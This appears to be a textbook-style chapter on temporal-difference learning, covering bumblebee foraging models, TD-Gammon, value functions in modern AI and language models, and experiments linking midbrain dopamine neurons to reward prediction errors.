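A learner that overvalues an action discovers the mistake by taking the action, but undervaluing an action can be a lasting mistake because the learner avoids it. This asymmetry may explain a well-known preference in bumblebees.

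### Bees and the safe flower

*Animal Choice Behavior and the Evolution of Cognitive Architecture* (Real, 1991) describes an experiment in which five bumblebees foraged, one at a time, among 100 blue and 100 yellow cardboard flowers. Every blue flower held 2 microlitres of nectar. A third of the yellow flowers held 6 microlitres and the rest were empty, so both colours had the same average. The bees made 84% of their visits to blue flowers. When Real made yellow the constant colour and blue the variable one, 23% of visits went to blue. The bees chose roughly at random at the start of each foraging trip and formed their preference during it.

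Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski built a model of this behaviour, and published a fuller version with Christophe Person in 1995. The early version, described in *Foraging in an Uncertain Environment Using Predictive Hebbian Learning*, is based on VUMmx1, a neuron that sends fibres throughout the honeybee's brain and becomes active when the bee tastes sugar. According to *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (Niv, Joel and colleagues, 2002), the neuron also responds to stimuli that predict reward, but not to reward that the bee already expects.

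In the model, a unit called P represents this neuron. Its inputs are the nectar itself and the colours in view, each colour multiplied by a weight that stands for the nectar expected from it. P responds to changes in its input, so with γ = 1 its output is the temporal-difference error.

The 1995 model puts a simulated bee above a three-dimensional field of flowers and uses the prediction error, which is the output of P, to steer it. A high output makes the bee likely to keep its heading, and a low output makes it likely to turn in a random direction. There is no nectar in flight, but the error becomes positive if the bee turns from a less valuable colour towards a more valuable one. When the bee lands, the error is the nectar signal minus the prediction for the colour it has landed on, and the model also uses this error to correct that colour's weight.

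To compare their model with Real's data, Montague and colleagues left out the flight and had the model bee choose between colours with a softmax rule. At a learning rate of 0.9, the model made 83% of its visits to blue flowers, compared with the 85% they report for real bees. After the switch, the figures were 20% for the model and 23% for real bees. The model matched the real bees less closely at a learning rate of 0.1.

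The model doesn't yet show that learning alone produces the preference, because its nectar signal levels off as the volume rises. If 6 microlitres count for only twice as much as 2, the yellow flowers are worth on average two-thirds as much as the blue ones, so a learner with perfect knowledge of both colours would choose blue.

But learning can produce the preference even when reward is exactly proportional to nectar. Suppose a bee has a learning rate of 1, so it remembers only the last flower of each colour, and it puts the remembered microlitres into the softmax rule. Blue always has a value of 2. After a full yellow flower, yellow has a value of 6 and the bee chooses it 98% of the time, so it soon visits another yellow flower, which is empty two times in three. After an empty one, yellow has a value of 0 and the bee chooses it only 12% of the time, so the low value can last for many visits.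 In the long run, 83% of visits are to blue.

Most of this arises because the bee learns nothing about yellow flowers while it is visiting blue ones. If it could see into a random yellow flower at every step, the figure would be only 59%.

Real also tried a milder gamble, in which a third of the yellow flowers held 5 microlitres and the others 0.5. The share of the bees' visits that went to blue flowers fell to 62%. The same calculation predicts a smaller fall, to 75%. The close match in the first experiment also depends on how much each microlitre counts in the choice. If it counts for half as much, the calculation gives 65% instead of 83%.

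Niv and colleagues removed two arbitrary features of the 1995 model, a reward signal that levelled off and a hand-made learning rule, and let the rule evolve instead. Each simulated bee had 28 genes, which set its network's connections, how it made choices and the formula for changing its weights. Each bee made 100 landings, and those that gathered more nectar were more likely to become parents. Offspring inherited the genes but not the learned weights. Partway through each life, the researchers swapped the contents of the two flower colours, so bees born with a fixed preference did badly.

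In five of ten runs, each lasting 500 generations, the bees evolved to choose according to reward. All the successful networks changed their weights for colour only when nectar arrived. When Niv and colleagues tested the evolved bees on constant and variable flowers with the same average nectar, the bees preferred the constant ones. They did so even if they had evolved in a world without variable flowers, where selection could not have favoured caution about them. The researchers also proved mathematically that the preference follows from the learning.

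Real's rival explanation is that a bee takes longer to drink from a fuller flower, so its rate of energy gain rises less than in proportion to the nectar. A bee that maximizes this rate should therefore avoid variable flowers. Both explanations could be true of real bees. Experiments that Real cites suggest that bees' choices depend on at least the last three flowers and perhaps on no more. That favours fast learning, though not quite as fast as a rate of 0.9, at which the last flower of a colour accounts for nine-tenths of that colour's value. In any case, the evolved bees behave cautiously although nothing in their networks measures risk.

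### TD-Gammon

A bee choosing between two colours needs only two values, but backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, too many to store a value for each in a table. Searching deeply is also difficult, because the dice can fall in 21 ways and each roll allows about 20 moves. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) describes how his program learned to judge positions with a neural network.

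Gerald Tesauro's previous program, Neurogammon, had learned by imitating recorded expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself. At first, its only inputs were the number of pieces each side had at each point on the board. From these, the network estimated each side's probability of a normal win and of a double win. On each turn, it scored the position that each legal move would produce and chose the best for the side to move. It then used TD(λ) to shift its earlier estimates towards the new one. At the end of the game, it corrected its last estimate towards the actual result, which Samuel's checkers program had never done.

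The network began with random weights, so its first games were terrible and could last thousands of moves, compared with the usual 50 or 60 in human games. After a few thousand games, it had learned to hit exposed pieces and avoid exposing its own. More sophisticated ideas took tens of thousands of games to learn. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units played about as well as Neurogammon, although it had been given no expert knowledge of good play.

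Tesauro then created TD-Gammon 1.0 by adding Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs, which described features that experts considered important, such as the strength of a blockade. The table shows how TD-Gammon 1.0 and its successors did against some of the world's best players. The numbers of training games come from Sutton and Barto's textbook.

| Version | Training games | Look-ahead when playing | Opponents | Games played | Net result in points |
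|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 300,000 | Own move | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 800,000 | Own move and opponent's reply | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Own move and opponent's reply | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 |

Robertie, a former world champion, thought version 2.1 would be the favourite against any human in a long session, because it never got tired or careless.

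TD-Gammon also changed how experts played. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", or leaving one piece exposed on a valuable point in the hope of covering it next turn. TD-Gammon gave a higher rating to splitting the two pieces at the far end of the board. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis of both choices as played out by the program. A few top players tried the split and won tournaments with it, and others followed. Tesauro reports that slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments by 1995.

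The analysis is not fully independent, because the program played both sides of the games used to check its evaluations. The tournament results are better evidence, although players may copy a champion's opening for other reasons.

### What the search added

When TD-Gammon looked ahead, it used the rules to work out what might happen next, which is different from consulting a learned value. Version 1.0 used the rules only to list its own legal moves and chose among them using the network's learned values. It lost about a quarter of a point per game to some of the best players in the world, and Robertie thought it could win regional tournaments. The learned values must have been good for it to play this well, although the expert features also helped.

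Version 2.0 lost about 0.18 points per game and version 2.1 lost only 0.025. But version 2.0 had both more training and a deeper search than version 1.0, so the matches can't separate the two effects. Because of the luck of the dice, 40 or so games are also too few to measure small differences in skill.

The program's style of play also suggests that its judgement came from the values, while the search seems to have corrected errors of detail. Kit Woolsey, one of the game's most respected analysts, studied dozens of its games and thought it judged complicated positions far better than he did. He found it weaker where a human could calculate the best play exactly, as in some endgames. Tesauro expected that searching one move deeper would remove many of its endgame errors.

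The network's values were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is often larger than the gap between the best move and the next best. But choosing well requires only ranking the moves correctly. Tesauro argues that the network could still do this because the moves available on one turn lead to similar positions, and it makes nearly the same error on all of them.

Backgammon's dice helped as well. TD-Gammon always played the move it rated highest and never explored on purpose, but the dice still took it to new positions. They also helped bring even random games to an end, so there was always a real result to correct the estimates. Tesauro warned that a program for chess or Go, which involve no chance, would need some other source of variety. Researchers have since disputed how much temporal-difference learning contributed to TD-Gammon's success, because the dice and self-play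 might have allowed a cruder method to succeed too.

### Value functions in AI today

Learned values are still central to programs that play games. In 2015 DeepMind combined Q-learning with a deep neural network to learn 49 Atari games from screen images. Its later program AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play, used a value network to evaluate the positions its search reached. But DeepMind trained that network on the final results of games, so AlphaZero's success is stronger evidence for learned values than for bootstrapping.

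In robotics, researchers commonly train an actor and a critic together in simulation. A walking robot takes hundreds of small steps before it is clear whether it will stay upright, and the critic can mark each one as better or worse than expected. After training, the robot needs only the actor to choose its actions.

Earlier methods for training language models on human feedback usually had a critic, but many training methods now leave it out. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced the critic with a comparison between answers, which they called group relative policy optimization. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program scores each one. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two out of eight are right, the average is 0.25. A right answer is then 0.75 above average and a wrong one 0.25 below. The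 program rescales these differences, then makes every word-piece in the better answers more likely and every one in the worse answers less likely.

The average gives each outcome a standard of comparison, as the value of the fork did in the lunch example. DeepSeek's researchers preferred it to a critic because a critic is typically about as large as the language model itself, so it needs a lot of memory and computation, and because a critic is hard to train when the only reward comes at the end of the answer. The comparison works because a program can easily give the model the same question again. The drawback, as in Monte Carlo learning, is that a correct step in a failed answer gets the same blame as the mistake.

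David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Sutton argue that this won't be enough. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that AI agents will learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, whereas current systems rely on human data and short exchanges. An agent that helps someone improve their health over many months cannot repeat the same months eight times, and it should not have to wait until the end to learn anything. They therefore want researchers to return to value functions and to methods that estimate them from unfinished sequences, which is the purpose of bootstrapping. However, their essay is an argument about future systems and includes no experiment comparing the two approaches.

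### Value signals inside language models

A language model may also contain something like a value estimate that nobody deliberately built into it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for one in Meta's Llama 3 70B. They gave the model simple learning tasks in its prompt, so it had to improve from the record of earlier attempts while its weights stayed the same.

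In one task, Llama chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose again to receive a reward. It played 100 separate experiments of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds of each. Llama did significantly better than chance and often found the best policy, while a smaller 8B version performed near chance. Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better than a rule based only on immediate reward.

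The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal activity from a small number of active features. They compared each feature with the temporal-difference error of a Q-learning program fitted to the task. The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the error and, like the error, jumped when the rewards or transitions changed unexpectedly. When they set this feature to zero, Llama earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Setting the least related feature in the same layer to zero did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning.

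In another task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning programs crossing a five-by-five grid. Removing four features that closely tracked the error made its predictions significantly worse, while removing unrelated features had very little effect. In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama saw a random walk through a network of named points and had to predict the next point. Its features had a correlation of up to 0.60 with the error of a temporal-difference learner that predicted future visits, compared with 0.18 for the surprise computed by a learner that only counted transitions. Removing the best-matching feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

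These tests show that the features affect behaviour, which a correlation alone could not show, but they don't establish that Llama carries out the temporal-difference update. Demircan and colleagues did not trace how the model computes or uses the signal, and they acknowledge that the match with Q-learning is imperfect. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the error. The researchers also trained new autoencoders for each task and studied the features of only one model.

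Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for similar signals in models solving mathematics problems. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would get the answer right. When they discarded the probe's least important inputs, they found that fewer than 1% of the units in a layer, which they called "value neurons", were enough to make the prediction.

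The researchers tested what the units do by setting the top 1% in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero. Averaged across four layers, the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, while removing the same number of random units left it at 74.6%. In one of those layers, removing the value neurons also reduced performance on two other reasoning tests but had little effect on recalling facts.

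The large fall in accuracy could have other causes. Some of the chosen units may have unusually large activations, so that removing them disrupts much else besides value. Xu and colleagues raise this possibility and call their causal evidence preliminary, although they state it more confidently in the abstract. The predictions made before the model starts its answer are also only modestly accurate. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.67 across four models and two tests, while question length alone scored 0.62.

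The same researchers trained a probe to detect changes in value. They had a model continue its answer many times from the end of each paragraph and measured how often it finished correctly. A paragraph that raised this success rate had a positive temporal-difference error. Again a small set of units carried most of the information, and the researchers named these "dopamine neurons". In their example, one unit's activity peaks when the model finds a crucial step and dips when it makes a logical error.

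To guide a model's reasoning, a program generated four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one that the probe scored highest. This raised average accuracy across three models to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program chose a candidate at random. But the outside program makes the choice, not the model. The model's weights stay fixed while it answers, and the experiments don't test whether it uses these units to correct any estimate of its own.

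## Dopamine neurons and the reward prediction error

The units that Xu and colleagues called "dopamine neurons" in language models are named after cells in the midbrain. Recordings from monkeys showed that these cells' bursts of firing depend much more on reward, and on whether the monkey already expects it, than on movement, even though people who lose many of these cells develop Parkinson's disease and have great trouble moving.

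### Apple, juice and a lever

In the 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues used fine electrodes to record the electrical impulses of single neurons in the midbrains of awake monkeys. They identified dopamine neurons by their long impulses and low firing rate. This test is indirect, but researchers have since identified dopamine neurons with more certainty using genetic methods and found the same main patterns.

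*A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) describes several of these experiments. In one, a monkey reached into a covered box that held a piece of apple on a wire. When the monkey chose when to reach, over 80% of the neurons fired a burst as its hand touched the apple. The arm movement alone produced no burst, and neither did searching an empty box or touching the bare wire. In another version, the door of the box opened suddenly as a signal to reach. After training, 77% of the neurons fired a burst when the door opened and did not respond to the apple.

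In the best-known recordings, a small light came on, a monkey moved its hand from a resting key to a lever, and half a second later it received a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, the dopamine neurons fired a burst after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on, and the neurons fired a burst after the light instead of after the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its resting rate at the time the juice usually came.

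*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reports that each of these responses occurred in 55% to 80% of dopamine neurons. The bursts were the same for apple and for juice. A puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not produce them.

The table compares the recordings with the temporal-difference error, $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. As in the earlier juice example, the juice is worth 1, γ = 1, and the state before the light has a value of 0.

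| Event | Reward, $r$ | Value of new state, $\gamma V(s')$ | Value of old state, $V(s)$ | Error, $\delta$ | Recorded firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Light, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Juice after the light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Little or no change |
| No juice after the light | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Drop below resting rate |

The drop in the last row comes more than a second after the light, and no new sight or sound triggers it. The monkey's brain must therefore keep track of when the juice is due.

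The dopamine neurons did not keep firing while the monkey waited for its juice. In 1993 Schultz's group took this to mean that they do not represent expectations. Montague and colleagues pointed out that an error signal should be absent during the wait, because the value is high but doesn't change from one moment to the next, so the difference is zero.

The theory also accounts for a subtler result from two other tasks, in which one light indicated which of two levers the monkey should press and a second light signaled when to press it. When the second light always came exactly one second after the first, the trained monkey's dopamine neurons did not respond to it. They did respond when the delay after the first light went off varied randomly between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds. The second light came before juice in both tasks, but its arrival was a surprise only when the delay varied.

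### The 1996 and 1997 proposals

Montague and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons broadcast the temporal-difference error to the rest of the brain. They reused unit P from their bee model to represent a small group of these neurons. P receives a reward signal and, through the cortex, the current prediction of future reward.

To make a prediction that lasts until the juice arrives, the model needs a clock. It divides the time after the light into steps and gives each step an input of its own, $x_i$, which is 1 at that step and 0 at all others. Each input has an adjustable weight, $w_i$:

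$$V(t) = \sum_i w_i\,x_i(t) \qquad\qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,x_i(t-1)\,\delta(t)$$

Each step after the light is therefore a separate state, and the second formula is the earlier one-step update in new notation. The update changes only the weight of the input that was active just before the error.

In the simulation, the light came on at step 41 and the juice arrived at step 54. Over about 60 trials, the largest prediction error moved from the juice to the light. The researchers withheld the juice on every fifteenth trial, and each time the output fell at step 54, as the firing of the monkeys' dopamine neurons did when juice failed to come.

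The clock was an assumption, as Schultz, Dayan and Montague wrote that virtually nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over such periods. This assumption affects what the model predicts when juice comes at an unusual time. If the juice comes half a second early or late, the model produces a positive error when it arrives, and the monkeys' neurons did fire a burst then. But after early juice, the model also produces a negative error at the usual time, because the weights for the remaining steps still predict reward. In the recordings, firing dropped at the usual time only when the juice was late.

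The 1997 paper added a prediction about chains of cues. Once a monkey has learned that one light is followed by a second light and then by juice, its dopamine neurons should fire a burst only at the first light. If the second light fails to appear, firing should drop when that light was due, before the juice is due. The Rescorla–Wagner rule produces no error at that point.

Both papers also suggested that the error could influence choices directly. Montague and colleagues tested this with a card game in which the reward from each of two decks depended on how many of the last 40 cards the player had taken from deck A. The best strategy was to take about 80% of cards from deck A. The model took only 30% to 41%, close to the point where both decks gave the same reward, because it compared the decks' recent rewards without learning how its own choices changed them. In preliminary experiments,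 most people also stayed near that point and so missed the best strategy. This similarity supports the algorithm as a model of behaviour, but only weakly, because many other simple strategies lead to the same point.

Schultz and colleagues acknowledged another weakness of broadcasting the prediction error as a single number. The error is the same whether the unexpected reward is food or water, so an animal that learned from it alone might approach food when it was thirsty. They expected other brain systems to identify the reward.

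### Which parts of the brain are the critic and the actor?

If dopamine neurons carry the error that corrects both the critic and the actor, both should be among the areas they project to.

Montague and colleagues named the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum, and the amygdala as possible sites for learning predictions, but did not commit to particular locations. Because the upper (dorsal) part of the striatum helps to control movement, they thought that dopamine there would influence the choice of actions. The 1997 paper placed the calculation of the error in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons, and also named the striatum as a place where dopamine could affect choice.

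The two papers' suggestions put the critic in the accumbens and amygdala and the actor in the dorsal striatum, although neither paper labelled a region "actor" or "critic". The dopamine neurons are separate from both, and combine the critic's predictions with reward to produce the error. In 1995, James Houk, James Adams and Barto had instead assigned the two roles to adjacent compartments within the striatum.

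The wiring of the striatum makes it a plausible place for this kind of learning. Fibres from the cortex carry information about the animal's situation to tiny spines on striatal neurons, and dopamine fibres reach the same spines. A burst of dopamine could therefore strengthen the cortical connections that had just been active, as the product of $x_i$ and δ does in the model.

In a 2004 brain-imaging experiment, John O'Doherty and colleagues compared the ventral (lower) and dorsal (upper) parts of the human striatum. Activity in the ventral part tracked the prediction error both when people chose between pictures to earn juice and when a computer chose for them. Activity in the dorsal part tracked it only when people chose. This fits the idea that the ventral striatum acts as the critic and the dorsal striatum as the actor, although the scanner measured blood oxygen, which is only indirectly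 related to the firing of neurons.

### Blocking in dopamine neurons

The first recordings all paired a surprising reward with learning, so they could not show whether the neurons' responses depended on the surprise or only on the pairing. In *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001) separated the two with Kamin's blocking design in two monkeys.

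The monkeys first learned that picture A led to juice and picture B did not. The researchers then added picture X to A and picture Y to B, and gave juice after both pairs. X and Y came before juice equally often. But A already predicted the juice, so the prediction error after A and X was close to zero, while the juice after B and Y was unexpected. The researchers then showed X and Y alone, without juice.

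The monkeys licked for a median of 323 milliseconds after Y and 0 milliseconds after X, so they had learned about Y but not about X. Of the 85 dopamine neurons tested, 39 fired a burst to Y but not to X, 16 responded to both, 30 responded to neither and none responded to X alone.

Responses at the time of the juice showed the same difference. In early trials with the pairs, 19 of 38 neurons responded to juice after B and Y, compared with nine after A and X. When Y appeared alone without juice, firing dropped in 30 of the 85 neurons at the time the juice would have come, but in only one after X.

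Waelti and colleagues concluded that the 16 neurons that responded to X probably responded to B and X because the two pictures resembled those that predicted juice, rather than because the two pictures predicted juice themselves. Thirteen of these neurons had also responded to B before B had ever come with juice, and when the researchers unexpectedly gave juice after B, neurons still responded strongly to the juice.

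The experiment is strong evidence that dopamine bursts track prediction errors, but the researchers tested only neurons that responded to unexpected juice, about 75% to 80% of the dopamine neurons they found. It also does not distinguish temporal-difference learning from the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which gives the same errors when the juice arrives.

### How closely the sizes match

Many equations would put just three categories of response, a burst, no change and a drop, in the right order. Hannah Bayer and Paul Glimcher tested the match more exactly in 2005. Their monkeys had to learn by trial and error when to move their eyes to a target, and the amount of juice they received depended on their timing.

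If the monkey corrects its prediction by a fraction α of each error, the prediction is a weighted average of past rewards, with recent ones counting most. The error on trial $n$ is then

$$\delta_n = r_n - \alpha\,r_{n-1} - \alpha(1-\alpha)\,r_{n-2} - \alpha(1-\alpha)^2\,r_{n-3} - \dots$$

With α = 0.5, the present reward has a weight of 1 and the previous ones have weights of −0.5, −0.25, −0.125 and so on. Bayer and Glimcher used regression to estimate the weights that best predicted each neuron's firing from the present and earlier rewards. The present reward had a positive weight, and recent rewards had negative weights that shrank towards zero for earlier trials, much as the equation predicts.

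The match held only for positive errors. When the reward was worse than predicted, firing dropped, but the size of the drop did not track the size of the error. A neuron that fires five times a second at rest produces on average less than one impulse in 150 milliseconds, so it can't fire much less in that time. In 2007 Bayer, Brian Lau and Glimcher reported that the length of the pause did vary with the size of negative errors. Measurements in rats have also shown that dopamine release represents positive and negative errors symmetrically.

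Another test concerned the reward term, $r$. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* describes recordings from 83 neurons in monkeys that saw one of three cues, each followed by one of two equally likely amounts of juice. The pairs were 0.1 and 0.4 millilitres, 0.5 and 0.8, and 0.9 and 1.2. The larger amount was always 0.15 millilitres above the average for its cue, so a neuron that tracked volume should have responded to it equally in all three cases. The responses varied with how much the extra juice was worth to the monkey in that range, which the researchers had estimated separately using its choices between gambles. This suggests that $r$ is the reward's worth to the animal rather than its physical amount.

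Single neurons show this pattern less consistently than the averages do. In *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, researchers changed the timing or number of rewards and compared each neuron's firing in the first five trials after the change with its firing in the last five. Of 44 reward-responsive neurons in normal rats, 13 changed their firing significantly when the reward was better than expected and 7 when it was worse. The group as a whole shifted in the predicted directions, and five trials may be too few to detect a change in a single slow-firing neuron.

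### What a match can prove

The recordings rule out three simpler explanations of the neurons' activity. The neurons don't just signal reward, because they stop responding to juice that the monkey expects. They don't just signal surprise, because their firing drops when expected juice doesn't arrive, which is also surprising. Their activity can't be a plain prediction of reward either, because a prediction would last throughout the wait for the juice.

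The match does not establish that the brain runs the algorithm. At least three other possibilities fit the same recordings:

- The signal may have no effect on learning. A neuron could track the error because it receives input from a learning system elsewhere, or because it helps to direct attention or prepare movement.
- A different rule may produce the signal. In a task with one cue and one reward, several learning rules give a burst at the cue and none at the reward, and the tasks that would separate them are more complicated.
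- The burst at the cue may do a different job from the burst at the reward. In the equation both are errors and both teach, but the cue burst might instead carry the prediction of reward that the cue has acquired.

Researchers can test the first and third possibilities by changing the signal and measuring what the animal learns. For the second, they need to look more closely at how the signal develops and how the brain computes it.

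### Changing the signal

In 2006 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues gave volunteers either L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine, or haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. The volunteers repeatedly chose between abstract symbols, some with different chances of winning a pound and others with different chances of losing one.

The L-DOPA group chose the better winning symbol more often than the haloperidol group, but the two groups were about equally good at avoiding losses. Brain scans also showed that the striatum responded more strongly to reward prediction errors under L-DOPA than under haloperidol. When the researchers used this difference in response to set the size of the reward in a reinforcement-learning model, the model reproduced the difference in choices.

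This links dopamine to human learning, but doesn't show that brief bursts of dopamine are responsible. Both drugs act throughout the brain for hours, so they could have changed motivation or the way people used what they had learned.

Optogenetics gives much finer control. Researchers make chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then switch those neurons on or off with light sent through a fibre into the brain. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used it in 2013 to prevent blocking in rats. The rats first learned that one cue predicted sugar water, then received the same reward after that cue and a second one were presented together. When the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons as the reward arrived, the rats later went to the reward port in response to the second cue alone. Stimulation at other times did not have this effect.

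In terms of the equation, the stimulation replaced an error of zero with a positive error. Steinberg and colleagues also stimulated the neurons when an expected reward failed to appear, and the rats were slower to stop responding to the cue.

However, the stimulation might have acted as an extra reward. An extra reward would also make the outcome better than predicted and so reverse the blocking, even if natural dopamine bursts had no role in learning. Rats will press a bar to stimulate the pathways of dopamine neurons and, as Schultz and colleagues mention, often prefer this to food and sex.

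*Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation* addresses this objection. The researchers taught rats that two lights led to two kinds of pellet, then added a new sound to each light. They stimulated dopamine neurons 20 times a second for one second as one of the pellets arrived, to check that this could teach the rats about a sound they would otherwise ignore. Rats would press a lever for stimulation at this frequency only if every press produced it. At 50 times a second, they worked hard for it and treated it as a particular reward. So stimulation close to the natural rate seems able to teach without being much of a reward, though this may not hold in experiments that use stronger stimulation.

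If dopamine carries a full error signal, a brief pause in firing should change learning in the opposite direction from a burst. Chun Yun Chang and colleagues tested this in 2016 using a design called over-expectation. A rat first learns that each of two cues predicts a reward. The cues are then presented together, followed by only the usual reward. Because this is less than the two predictions combined, the rat later responds less to each cue. The researchers modified the training so that it would not normally cause this decline, then briefly silenced dopamine neurons as the reward arrived. The rats' responses to the cue declined as if the reward had been smaller than expected. This makes it harder to explain the effect of stimulation as a boost to attention, because a pause and a burst change learning in opposite directions.

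These experiments changed dopamine at the time of the reward, but temporal-difference learning also depends on errors when a cue arrives. In 2020 Etienne Maes and colleagues tested whether the dopamine burst at a cue drives learning or only represents the prediction. They taught rats that cue A led to food, then silenced the rats' dopamine neurons at the start of A in two procedures.

| Procedure | If the burst at A is an error | If the burst at A is the prediction | Result |
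|---|---|---|---|
| New cue, then A, without food | The new cue gains no value | Depends on what does the teaching | The new cue gained no value |
| A together with a new cue, then food | Blocking continues, because A still predicts the food | Blocking fails, because the food becomes surprising | Blocking continued |

The first procedure is second-order conditioning, as with Pavlov's black square and metronome. Removing the error at the start of A should prevent learning about the earlier cue. The second procedure distinguishes between the two explanations. Silencing the neurons did not make the rats behave as though the food were unexpected, so the prediction must persist without the burst. *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* also interprets the experiment as showing that the neurons encode the error and not the prediction.

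The first result is less certain on its own because cancelling a burst exactly is difficult. If the light pushed firing below its resting rate, it would have created a negative error that also hindered learning. The blocking result doesn't have this weakness, since a negative error at the start of A should not make the food less surprising.

### The burst that moves backwards

For many years, one prediction of the algorithm seemed to fail. In the simple version, value spreads back one step per trial, so the burst should move gradually from the reward to the cue. In Schultz's recordings, the burst at the juice reward shrank while another grew at the light cue, with no obvious burst in between.

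Montague and colleagues anticipated this in 1996. In their simulation, the error during the middle trials is spread over many steps, so it is small at each one. If a neuron changes its firing only when its input is large enough, an observer would see bursts at the juice and at the light but nothing moving between them. Eligibility traces would also make the movement harder to see, because they let the very first reward raise the value of the cue.

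In 2022, Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues recorded dopamine signals in mice as they learned that an odour predicted water a few seconds later. Over many trials, the signal moved gradually back from the time of the water towards the odour. This shift occurred both in the activity of dopamine neurons and in the release of dopamine in the lower striatum.

The gradual shift is evidence for bootstrapping in particular. A Monte Carlo learner could also end up with a burst at the odour, but it would not be expected to produce one in the middle of the wait. The intermediate burst suggests that value builds up first at moments close to the reward and then spreads back to earlier ones.

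### A circuit that computes the difference

None of this explains how the brain subtracts one prediction from the next. To find out, Campbell, Ra and colleagues studied the connections between the striatum and the dopamine neurons in mice (*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, 2025 preprint).

The researchers first replaced reward with artificial stimulation. After one odour, light activated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens on 75% of trials, with a strength matched to a drop of water. No stimulation followed another odour. In five mice, the dopamine system gradually developed a burst of activity at the first odour, a drop when the stimulation failed to come, and a smaller response to stimulation that the odour predicted. Three mice without the light-sensitive protein developed none of these responses.

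The learned responses were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water, and an earlier study with a similar method had not found them. Campbell and colleagues suggest that their stimulation was weak and confined to one side of the brain, or that natural reward supplies something else that learning needs.

Training also changed neurons in the accumbens that carry the D1 dopamine receptor. They became more active after the first odour and stayed active through the wait, but did not respond to the dopamine itself. This is the pattern expected of the critic's value. Neurons with D2, the other main type of dopamine receptor, showed no such change.

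The researchers then activated the D1 neurons directly in mice that had not learned the task and measured the response of the dopamine neurons. If D1 neurons carry value, activating them should act like a sudden rise in value. The dopamine neurons fired a burst when the stimulation began and dropped below their resting rate when it ended. When the stimulation increased slowly and stopped abruptly, the response was small at first, with a clear drop at the end.

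During steady stimulation, the dopamine neurons settled slightly below their resting rate. A circuit that measured only changes would return to zero. But if the value stays at $V$ and no reward comes, the temporal-difference error is

$$\delta = 0 + \gamma V - V = -(1-\gamma)V$$

With γ = 0.9, a value that stays level at $V$ = 1 without reward gives a prediction error of γ$V$ − $V$ = −0.1. The error is negative because the value of a state should rise as a reward comes closer, so a level value means that the reward is no nearer. Under the formula, the drop should also be larger when $V$ is larger, and stronger stimulation did produce a larger drop.

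Campbell and colleagues fitted a filter that predicts dopamine release by adding recent D1 activity and subtracting slightly older activity. It accounted for 81% of the variation in dopamine release in data they had not used for fitting. A filter that measured only the change in D1 activity did substantially worse.

The balance between the added and subtracted parts gives an estimate of the discount factor, 0.53 per second. At that rate, a reward two seconds away would count for 28% of its full value, and one a minute away would count for almost nothing. Mice can work for more distant rewards, so this number can't fully explain their patience. Campbell and colleagues suggest that different dopamine neurons have different discount factors, which together could explain how animals value delayed rewards. An earlier study of mice gave an estimate of 0.56, but another gave about 0.9.

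To check that the circuit matters for natural rewards, the researchers trained mice to expect water after an odour, then injected a drug that silenced the accumbens. The dopamine response to the odour shrank and the response to expected water grew much larger, but the response to unexpected water did not change. This is the expected result if the drug removes part of the prediction that dopamine neurons subtract. The mice could still tell the odours apart, so other parts of the brain must also have stored something about them.

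The pathway that performs the subtraction is still unidentified. D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to, yet activating them made dopamine neurons fire more within a tenth of a second. The most likely explanation is that the D1 neurons silence other inhibitory cells that normally suppress the dopamine neurons, while a slower pathway supplies the negative part of the signal.

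## Where dopamine departs from the simple theory

In the simple theory, dopamine neurons broadcast a single number, the temporal-difference error, which corrects learned values. Dudhabhate and Costa observe that dopamine mostly behaves this way in tasks that a simple temporal-difference learner could solve. In other tasks, it rises when the error should be zero or responds to events unrelated to reward.

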